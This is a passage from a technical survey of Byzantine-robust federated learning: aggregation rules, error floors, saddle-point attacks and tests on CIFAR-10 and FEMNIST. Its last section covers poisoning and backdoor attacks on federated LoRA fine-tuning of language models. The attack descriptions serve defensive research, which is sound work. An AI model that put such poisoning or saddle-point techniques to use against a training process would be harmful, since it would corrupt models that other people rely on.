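The first term is the error a client would have if it knew its cluster exactly. The second is the error added by having to find the cluster, and the third is the error added by attackers. The third term grows with S because the prescribed radius does. With 1% attackers and constants ignored, the last two terms add up to 0.2σ² at S = 10σ but 0.52σ² at S = 50σ. Since the theorem requires only a lower limit on the separation, a client could avoid this growth by choosing the radius as if the clusters were closer together.

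The method converges for non-convex losses, and does so faster when the client's cluster is larger. However, the attackers must be few compared with that cluster, and choosing the radius requires knowing σ, S and the cluster's size.

Attackers who are a small minority overall can still outnumber the honest clients in one cluster. Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi (2025) study this case in *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model*. Each client has one sample with variance 1 from one of several equally common clusters and wants to estimate its cluster's mean. A client that uses only its own sample has an expected squared error of 1. They prove that when f of the n clients are corrupt, no method can get the average honest client's error below about 0.2f/(n − f). Their own method achieves roughly f/(n − f) when there are very many clients and the clusters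 are far apart. If a tenth of the clients are corrupt, the lower bound is about 0.02 and their method's error is about 0.11.

The server first discards isolated samples, then clusters the rest and takes a median in each cluster. It also compares the number of samples in each cluster with the number it expects from honest clients, and uses any excess to estimate how far attackers could have shifted the median. Each client then uses a collaboration level of λ = 1/(1 + g²), where g² is the resulting estimate of the squared error. This λ is computed from the data and varies with how heavily attackers have targeted the client's group. The method still requires the number of groups and the overall proportion of corrupt clients as inputs.

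The most harmful attack usually concentrates on a few groups. Their members gain almost nothing from collaborating, while everyone else gets nearly the full benefit, and the average error hides this difference. Managoli and colleagues note that attackers can prevent any single client, or even a whole group, from benefiting at all.

*Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) lets each client choose partners in every round by comparing gradients, so clients need not form fixed clusters. It guarantees convergence for convex and non-convex losses. It also mentions robustness to adversaries as a wider benefit of selecting partners, but the guarantees do not cover this.

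### Shared layers with a personal output

Clients can also share part of a model and keep the rest private. In *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning*, Le and Moothedath (2025) have clients share every layer of a neural network except the last. The server combines the shared layers with the geometric median or Krum, and each client fits its own final layer. They also found that new clients with little data could use the shared layers, even when Byzantine clients had taken part in training.

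Personal output layers can remove the floor from clients' different parameters, as Toso and colleagues proved, because honest clients then agree on how to improve the shared layers, apart from errors that shrink with more data or more rounds. In their bound, the part due to label noise under attack is of order

κσ² · (d₁/(τ(n − f)) + d₂/τ),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, τ is the number of samples per client in each round, d₁ is the number of shared parameters, and d₂ is the larger of d₁ and the number of parameters in one client's output layer. No λ appears, but someone has to decide which layers to share.

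They tested this on CIFAR-10, with two classes per client, and on FEMNIST. Each round included 50 honest clients and five Byzantine clients, which used either the mimic attack or ALIE. Personal output layers raised accuracy by 38 to 42 points on CIFAR-10, to about 88.5% under the mimic attack, and by 19 to 22 points on FEMNIST. The CIFAR-10 comparison favors the method because a personal layer only has to distinguish two classes, while the shared model has to choose among ten. Guessing between a client's two classes would score 50%, slightly above the shared model's accuracy under the mimic attack. Comparing the method with local training would show how much of the gain comes from collaboration.

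## Non-convex deep networks

For a deep network, the theorem on robust gradient descent guarantees only that the average squared gradient norm falls to κG²/(1 − κB²) or below. Deep networks do not in general satisfy the PL condition, so a small gradient does not guarantee that the loss is close to its minimum.

The average gradient can be small even when the model has not learned one of the classes. Suppose a class makes up a share q of the honest data, its gradient has length 1, and the model already fits everything else. The honest average gradient then has length q. If a digit makes up a tenth of the data, the squared length is 0.01, so a floor of 0.01 allows a model that gets every image of that digit wrong. For a class with 1% of the data, the squared length is 0.0001.

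The model may also have stopped at a saddle or a maximum. The loss ¼(θ² − 1)² is zero at its two minima, −1 and 1, and has a local maximum of ¼ at θ = 0. Its gradient, θ³ − θ, is zero at all three points. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, use this loss to show how much harm a small error can do. If attackers can shift the server's aggregate by up to E, where E is at most ½, they can cancel the true gradient whenever θ lies between −E and E, because its magnitude there is at most E. A model that starts in that range then never moves, and its loss stays at least 9/64 above the minimum. On the convex loss (θ − 1)², the damage is at most proportional to E.

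### The saddle-point attack

Near a saddle, the loss of a model with two parameters a and b might be ½a² − (h/2)b², where h is the downward curvature. The gradient is (a, −hb). Each step of ordinary gradient descent with step size γ shrinks a and multiplies b by 1 + γh, so the model leaves the saddle unless b is exactly zero.

Attackers can stop this whenever |b| is at most E/h, by making the second coordinate of the aggregate zero. Then b never changes and a shrinks to zero, so the server receives an aggregate close to zero, as it would at a minimum. For example, suppose h = 1 and b = 0.1, so the true second coordinate is −0.1, and four honest clients send −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.2 for it. A single attacker that sends a large positive number makes the median 0.

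The usual way to escape a saddle is to move the model to a random nearby point. If the server picks a point uniformly from a disc of radius r around the saddle, the attackers can hold the model there with probability

(2/π) · (arcsin q + q√(1 − q²)), where q = E/(hr),

and with certainty if q is 1 or more. For E = 0.1 and h = 1, they always succeed at r = 0.1. Their chance drops to 61% at r = 0.2 and 13% at r = 1. The perturbation therefore has to be large compared with E/h, and the server may need several attempts.

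Yin and colleagues use this in an algorithm called ByzantinePGD. The server runs robust gradient descent until the norm of the aggregate is at most 3E. It then moves the model to a random point within a chosen radius and takes a limited number of further steps. If the model travels far enough from that random point, the server treats this as an escape from a saddle and continues from the new position. If the model stays nearby in every attempt, the server outputs the original point. Because this test uses distance, the server doesn't have to estimate the loss, which would need its own defence against false reports.

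The proof compares two starting points that differ only along the direction of downward curvature. Gradient descent widens the gap between them at every step. If the gap is wide enough at the start, the attackers' errors cannot close it, so at least one of the two runs must escape the saddle point. The starting points from which attackers can prevent escape therefore form a thin slab. For the radius that Yin and colleagues choose, the slab fills at most half of the ball of possible starting points, so ten attempts all fail with probability below 0.1%.

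The final gradient has norm at most 4E, and the downward curvature in any direction is at most of order (E²d)^(1/5), ignoring a logarithm, where d is the number of parameters. No algorithm that receives only such inexact gradients can guarantee downward curvature below order √E, and Yin and colleagues leave open whether their algorithm is optimal. The curvature guarantee is weak for large networks. A 1-smooth loss never has curvature above 1, so with a million parameters the bound is informative only when E is below 0.001, even ignoring its constant factor of 1,900.

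Yin and colleagues assume IID data only to calculate E. The escape theorem requires only a bound on the aggregate's error at every model. Under the uniform bound G, any (f, κ)-robust rule has an error of at most √κ · G when clients send exact gradients. Substituting this for E gives a guarantee on non-IID data, with a final squared gradient norm of at most 16κG². If B is positive, the error has no fixed bound and the proof would need changes.

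Stronger results exist for non-IID data when there are no attackers. *Second-Order Guarantees in Federated Learning* (2020) shows that federated averaging escapes saddle points even when clients take different numbers of local steps. *Escaping Saddle Points in Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Distributed SGD* (Chen, Li and Chi, 2023) proves the same for a method in which clients compress their messages.

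### Noisy gradients and clients' records

ByzantinePGD needs gradients precise enough to keep E small in every round. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) allows noisy gradients. The server sums each client's gradients over a short window of rounds and over a long one. For each window, it finds a client whose sum is within a threshold of more than half of the clients' sums, and permanently excludes every client whose sum is more than twice that threshold away from that client's sum. It then averages the remaining clients' gradients and adds a little Gaussian noise to escape saddle points.

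This method, SafeguardSGD, has no error floor and works for any f below n/2. Ignoring logarithms and the smoothness constants, it needs about

(Δ₀d/ε⁴) · ((f/n)² + 1/n)

rounds, where Δ₀ is again the excess loss of the starting model. At least a constant fraction of the models it visits then have a gradient no longer than ε and a downward curvature of at most √ε. With 100 clients, ten attackers only double the number of rounds. For ε = 0.0001 and a million parameters, the limit on curvature is 0.01, compared with about 0.4 for ByzantinePGD without its constants. If the server only wants a stationary point, the factor d disappears. In tests on deep networks, SafeguardSGD generally converged faster and to a higher accuracy than earlier methods.

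The theorem depends on IID data, which give every honest client's gradient the same expected value, so that their sums differ only by noise. Noise of length 1 per round adds up to about 100 over 10,000 rounds. But if a client's unusual data shift its expected gradient by 0.1, its sum drifts by 1,000 over the same rounds, and the server permanently excludes it. A threshold loose enough to keep this client would let attackers add a constant bias of similar size, which brings back an error floor.

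Karimireddy and colleagues use client momentum to handle noisy gradients on non-IID data, but they prove convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point. No one appears to have proved that a method escapes saddle points when gradients are noisy, data are non-IID and some clients are Byzantine.

### Exact convergence under interpolation

The floor vanishes if G = 0. This can happen under interpolation, where every honest gradient is zero at the model that fits all the data. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large enough networks typically satisfy this condition, which makes it the main hope for exact convergence on non-IID data.

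Their theorem assumes that the variance of the honest gradients is at most B²‖∇ℒ(θ)‖². It also needs f/n < 1/(60cB²), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. The average squared gradient is then at most of order

(1/(1 − 60cB²f/n)) · (σ√((LΔ₀/T) · (cf/n + 1/n)) + LΔ₀/T),

which falls to zero as the number of rounds T grows. As training proceeds, the honest gradients shrink together, so attackers have less and less variation to hide in. The rule must tighten as the honest messages converge, which centred clipping with a fixed radius does not do.

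Interpolation also weakens the saddle-point attack. If G = 0 and κB² < 1, the aggregate's error is always smaller than the gradient, so attackers can slow training near a saddle but cannot cancel a non-zero gradient.

Even with interpolation, the number of attackers that can be tolerated is limited, and the limit depends on B. The table shows how large B² can be with 20 clients. The middle columns use the later condition κB² < 1, which applies to exact gradients, and the last column uses the breakdown point.

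| Byzantine clients | Theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues, if c = 1 | Trimmed mean | Self-tuning clipping | Limit for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 1 | 3 |

### Whether class-split data meet the limit

If one fifth of the clients are Byzantine, B² must be below 3. A simple calculation suggests that data split by class can easily exceed this limit. Suppose equal numbers of honest clients hold each of K classes, and the gradients for different classes are orthogonal and equal in length. The variance of these gradients is then K − 1 times the squared length of their mean. With ten digits as the classes, B² is therefore at least 9 if G = 0, and the breakdown point is at most 1/11.

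The ratio is also 9 when the model has learned nine digits and only the clients with the tenth still send large gradients. Suppose there are 50 clients, of which ten are Byzantine and four honest ones hold each digit. If the attackers send zero, 46 of the 50 messages are zero or close to it. A rule that tolerates ten attackers must then return roughly zero, because the four remaining messages could all be attacks. Training stalls with one digit unlearned, even though the network is large enough to fit all ten.

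An untrained network can be worse. At the start it gives each digit a probability of about 10%, and raising the probability of one digit lowers the others, so the gradients for different digits partly oppose each other. If s is the cosine of the angle between two digits' average features in the last hidden layer, and these averages are equally long, the ratio for the output weights is

10/(1 − s) − 1.

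ReLU units replace negative values with zero, so their features are never negative. This means s is at least 0 and the ratio is at least 9. At s = 0.5, the ratio is 19. A positive G could account for some of this spread, but then the error floor returns.

Interpolation does not guarantee that the assumption holds with G = 0 at every model. If all the weights and biases of a ReLU network are zero and the ten digits are equally common, the honest average gradient is zero. But a client that holds only one digit has a gradient with squared length 0.9, which comes from the output biases, so no finite B satisfies the assumption with G = 0. The convergence proof uses the assumption only at models reached during training, so this matters only if training passes close to such a point.

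Karimireddy and colleagues appear to have made the only measurement of B² for deep networks under attack. They estimated it while training convolutional networks of different widths on class-split MNIST with the geometric median, and found that B² fell as the networks grew. In related runs with 20 clients, three of them Byzantine, wider networks also reached a lower training loss. That trend supports the case for interpolation, but with three attackers in 20, any algorithm requires B² below 4.7, and their theorem with c = 1 requires B² below 0.11. Allouah and colleagues also estimated G and B, but for logistic regression.

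### Millions of parameters

Karimireddy and colleagues' bound for the coordinate-wise median with bucketing has a factor of d, the number of parameters, which makes it useless for a network with a million parameters. The later bounds on κ have no such factor, because the median's squared error in each coordinate is at most κ times the variance in that coordinate. Adding up the coordinates gives the same κ for the whole vector.

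Dimension still matters because the variance also adds up over coordinates. For IID data with m samples per client, Yin and colleagues bound the attackers' contribution to the gradient error at order (f/n)√(d/m) for the median and (f/n)d/√m for the trimmed mean. With 10% attackers, 1,000 samples per client and a million parameters, these bounds are about 3 and 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

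With iterative filtering, attackers contribute much less error, of order √(f/(nm)), or 0.01 here. The method repeatedly finds the direction in which the messages vary most and removes outliers along it, so its error depends on the variance in one direction instead of the total variance. Its guarantee requires f to be at most n/4. But sampling error is of order √(d/(nm)), about 3 with 100 clients, so attackers are not the main problem in this example.

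*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* applies a similar spectral method to non-IID data. One version of its bound on gradient dissimilarity, for gradients with heavier tails, requires on the order of d log(md) samples per client, which is tens of millions for a model with a million parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues object that such methods take time at least on the order of d², which is infeasible for large networks.

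Rules that compare distances have a different weakness. Suppose each of 1.3 million coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation 0.001, and the true gradient has length 0.5. Two honest messages are then about 1.61 apart. An attacker that sends the exact negative of the true gradient is only about 1.52 from each honest message, because its own message contains no noise. Krum therefore selects the attacker's message, even on IID data. Momentum and larger batches reduce the spread caused by noise.

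Tripathi and colleagues try to avoid the problem by running Krum in a space with at most 50 dimensions, which they construct from past aggregates. In their CIFAR-10 test, with two of ten clients Byzantine, this raised accuracy, averaged over rounds and settings, from 26% with ordinary Krum to 46%. The geometric median (53%), the trimmed mean (52%) and MultiKrum (50%) still did better. The new rule beat the geometric median, by 50% to 40%, against an attack designed to stay within the space of past aggregates. It took 1.3 seconds per round, compared with 7 milliseconds for ordinary Krum, on a network with only about 10,000 parameters.

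### Smoothness, and bounds that cover every model

The convergence theorems also assume that the loss is L-smooth. ReLU networks violate this assumption because a unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero, so the gradient of the loss can jump too.

Networks with smooth units can also violate the smoothness assumption, because their layers multiply one another. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer can have the loss ½(ab − 1)², which is minimal wherever ab = 1. The largest curvature at these minima is a² + b², which is about 100 at a = 0.1 and b = 10 and can be arbitrarily large. No single smoothness constant L, or step size 1/L, therefore works for all weights.

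*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) replaces L with a limit that can grow with the length of the gradient. With momentum and a step size that is constant within each run but smaller for longer runs, the smallest expected gradient length falls to a floor proportional to the differences between honest clients, at a rate of order T^(−1/4). The result covers losses that are steep where they are sharply curved, but not the two-weight example, where the gradient is zero at points of unlimited curvature, or the gradient jumps in ReLU networks.

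If the weights stay within a bounded region, the two-weight loss is smooth there, and a finite L is enough for the proof. Allouah and colleagues define G and B over all possible models, but these bounds also need to hold only for the models reached during training, where they may be far smaller. Measuring them in a run without attackers would not be enough, because attackers can steer the model towards regions where honest clients disagree more. Some bound on how much honest clients differ is unavoidable, as Islamov and colleagues note, because robustness is impossible without one.

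Clients can also change the loss to make their gradients more similar. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), each client reweights its examples so that each class has the same total weight on every client. As the number of samples grows, the honest clients' gradient dissimilarity falls to zero. The method requires each client to have examples of every class, so it cannot help when each client holds only one class. Attackers can also distort the shared weights, and they do the most damage by putting all their weight on the class that honest clients weight least.

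### A test where most rules fell to chance

In 2025, Ergisi and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1.3 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using ten clients, three of them Byzantine. They compared their rule, PRODIGY, with other robust rules that they had strengthened with nearest-neighbour mixing. The table gives each rule's lowest final accuracy, in per cent, across five attacks: ALIE, flipped labels, reversed gradients and two strengths of inner-product manipulation. The non-IID data have α = 0.1, and guessing would score 10%.

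| Rule | IID, ten local steps, momentum | Non-IID, ten local steps, momentum | Non-IID, ten local steps, no momentum | Non-IID, one local step, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, without mixing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.6 | 15.9 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.6 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Geometric median | 80.8 | 12.1 | 21.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 79.9 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
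| Centred clipping | 37.8 | 25.5 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
| PRODIGY | 80.1 | 46.7 | 61.5 | 45.2 |

Combining mixing, momentum and local steps protects most of the aggregation rules on IID data but not on non-IID data, where the ALIE attack usually does the most harm.

PRODIGY gives each client two scores and multiplies them. It drops the f clients with the lowest products and averages the rest with weights proportional to their products. The proximity score is high when a client's message is close to the others, excluding its f − 1 nearest and f farthest. The dissimilarity score measures the spread of the message and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, relative to the length of their mean.

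The attacks in this test favor PRODIGY. In ALIE and inner-product manipulation, all three attackers send the same vector, so their group has no spread and their score is zero, however strong the attack. Attackers could avoid this by adding different noise to each copy. PRODIGY has no clear advantage when attackers send different vectors. Under reversed gradients with ten local steps and momentum, it reached 46.7%, compared with 64.0% for the plain mean. Ergisi and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees and attacks designed against their rule to future work.

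The other rules also failed on FEMNIST, where clients differ mainly in handwriting. When 30 of the 100 clients were Byzantine and used the ALIE attack, every other rule had an average accuracy of 22% or less, while PRODIGY reached 87.5%. In some settings the other rules' results varied by more than 30 points between three runs, so rankings among them mean little.

Tests like these use only α to describe how much clients differ. Dang and colleagues recommend also reporting explicit measures, such as distances between the clients' data distributions. To check the theorems, researchers would also have to report G and B, which depend on gradients and change during training.

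### Fine-tuning language models

Clients increasingly adapt a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a correction PQ, where P has few columns and Q has few rows. If W is 1,024 by 1,024 and P has eight columns, P and Q together have 16,384 parameters, 1/64 as many as W. Training fewer parameters makes the clients' messages much smaller and reduces the problems caused by high dimension.

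But combining adapters is harder than combining gradients, even when every client is honest. If one client has P = Q = 1 and another has P = Q = −1, both have the correction PQ = 1. Averaging P and Q separately gives 0 for each, so the combined correction is 0 instead of 1. A robust rule applied to the factors would also treat these two clients as opposites, although their corrections are identical. *CFLoRA* (2026) explains that the error from averaging factors separately builds up over rounds and grows as clients' data differ more.

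The server could combine the products PQ instead. However, their average generally needs a much larger adapter, and *LEAN* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that sending it can require as much communication as sending the full matrix. *LEAN* avoids averaging by keeping a library of small adapter pieces on the server. Each client borrows a random selection, trains them and puts them back. The paper proves convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point when there are no attackers. A Byzantine client could write anything into the pieces it borrows, and there is no aggregation step where a robust rule could stop it.

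Other theory for federated adapters also assumes honest clients. For non-convex losses, *FedRot-LoRA* (2026) bounds the error from averaging factors and reduces it by aligning them before averaging. Malinovskii proves convergence rates for a sequence of adapters, but treats Byzantine clients in a separate chapter. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) trains one factor at a time. Its theory covers linear regression with the smallest possible adapters, and "robust" in its title refers to having fewer trainable parameters or more clients. Training one factor at a time might still suit a robust rule, because when all clients share Q, averaging P gives the exact average of the products.

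The general non-convex theorem also applies to adapters if clients instead send one gradient of the factors per round and the weights stay in a region where the loss is smooth. G and B then describe the clients' adapter gradients, which no one appears to have measured under attack.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) considers federated LoRA with Byzantine clients that manipulate the aggregated adapter parameters. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study training at a single site in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* Using theory and experiments, they find that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to poisoning that aims to lower overall accuracy. Their attackers corrupt training data and do not send false updates.

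*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) tests Byzantine clients when fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, without adapters. Each client measures how its loss changes when the model moves in a few random directions, and the server combines these numbers with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. The server compares a few numbers per client instead of millions, which largely removes the problem of distances in high dimensions. On moderately non-IID data (α = 1), the worst attack lowered accuracy by about 1% on a sentiment task and by 7% to 8% on sentence inference and question classification. These data are much less skewed than the CIFAR-10 split on which the other rules failed.
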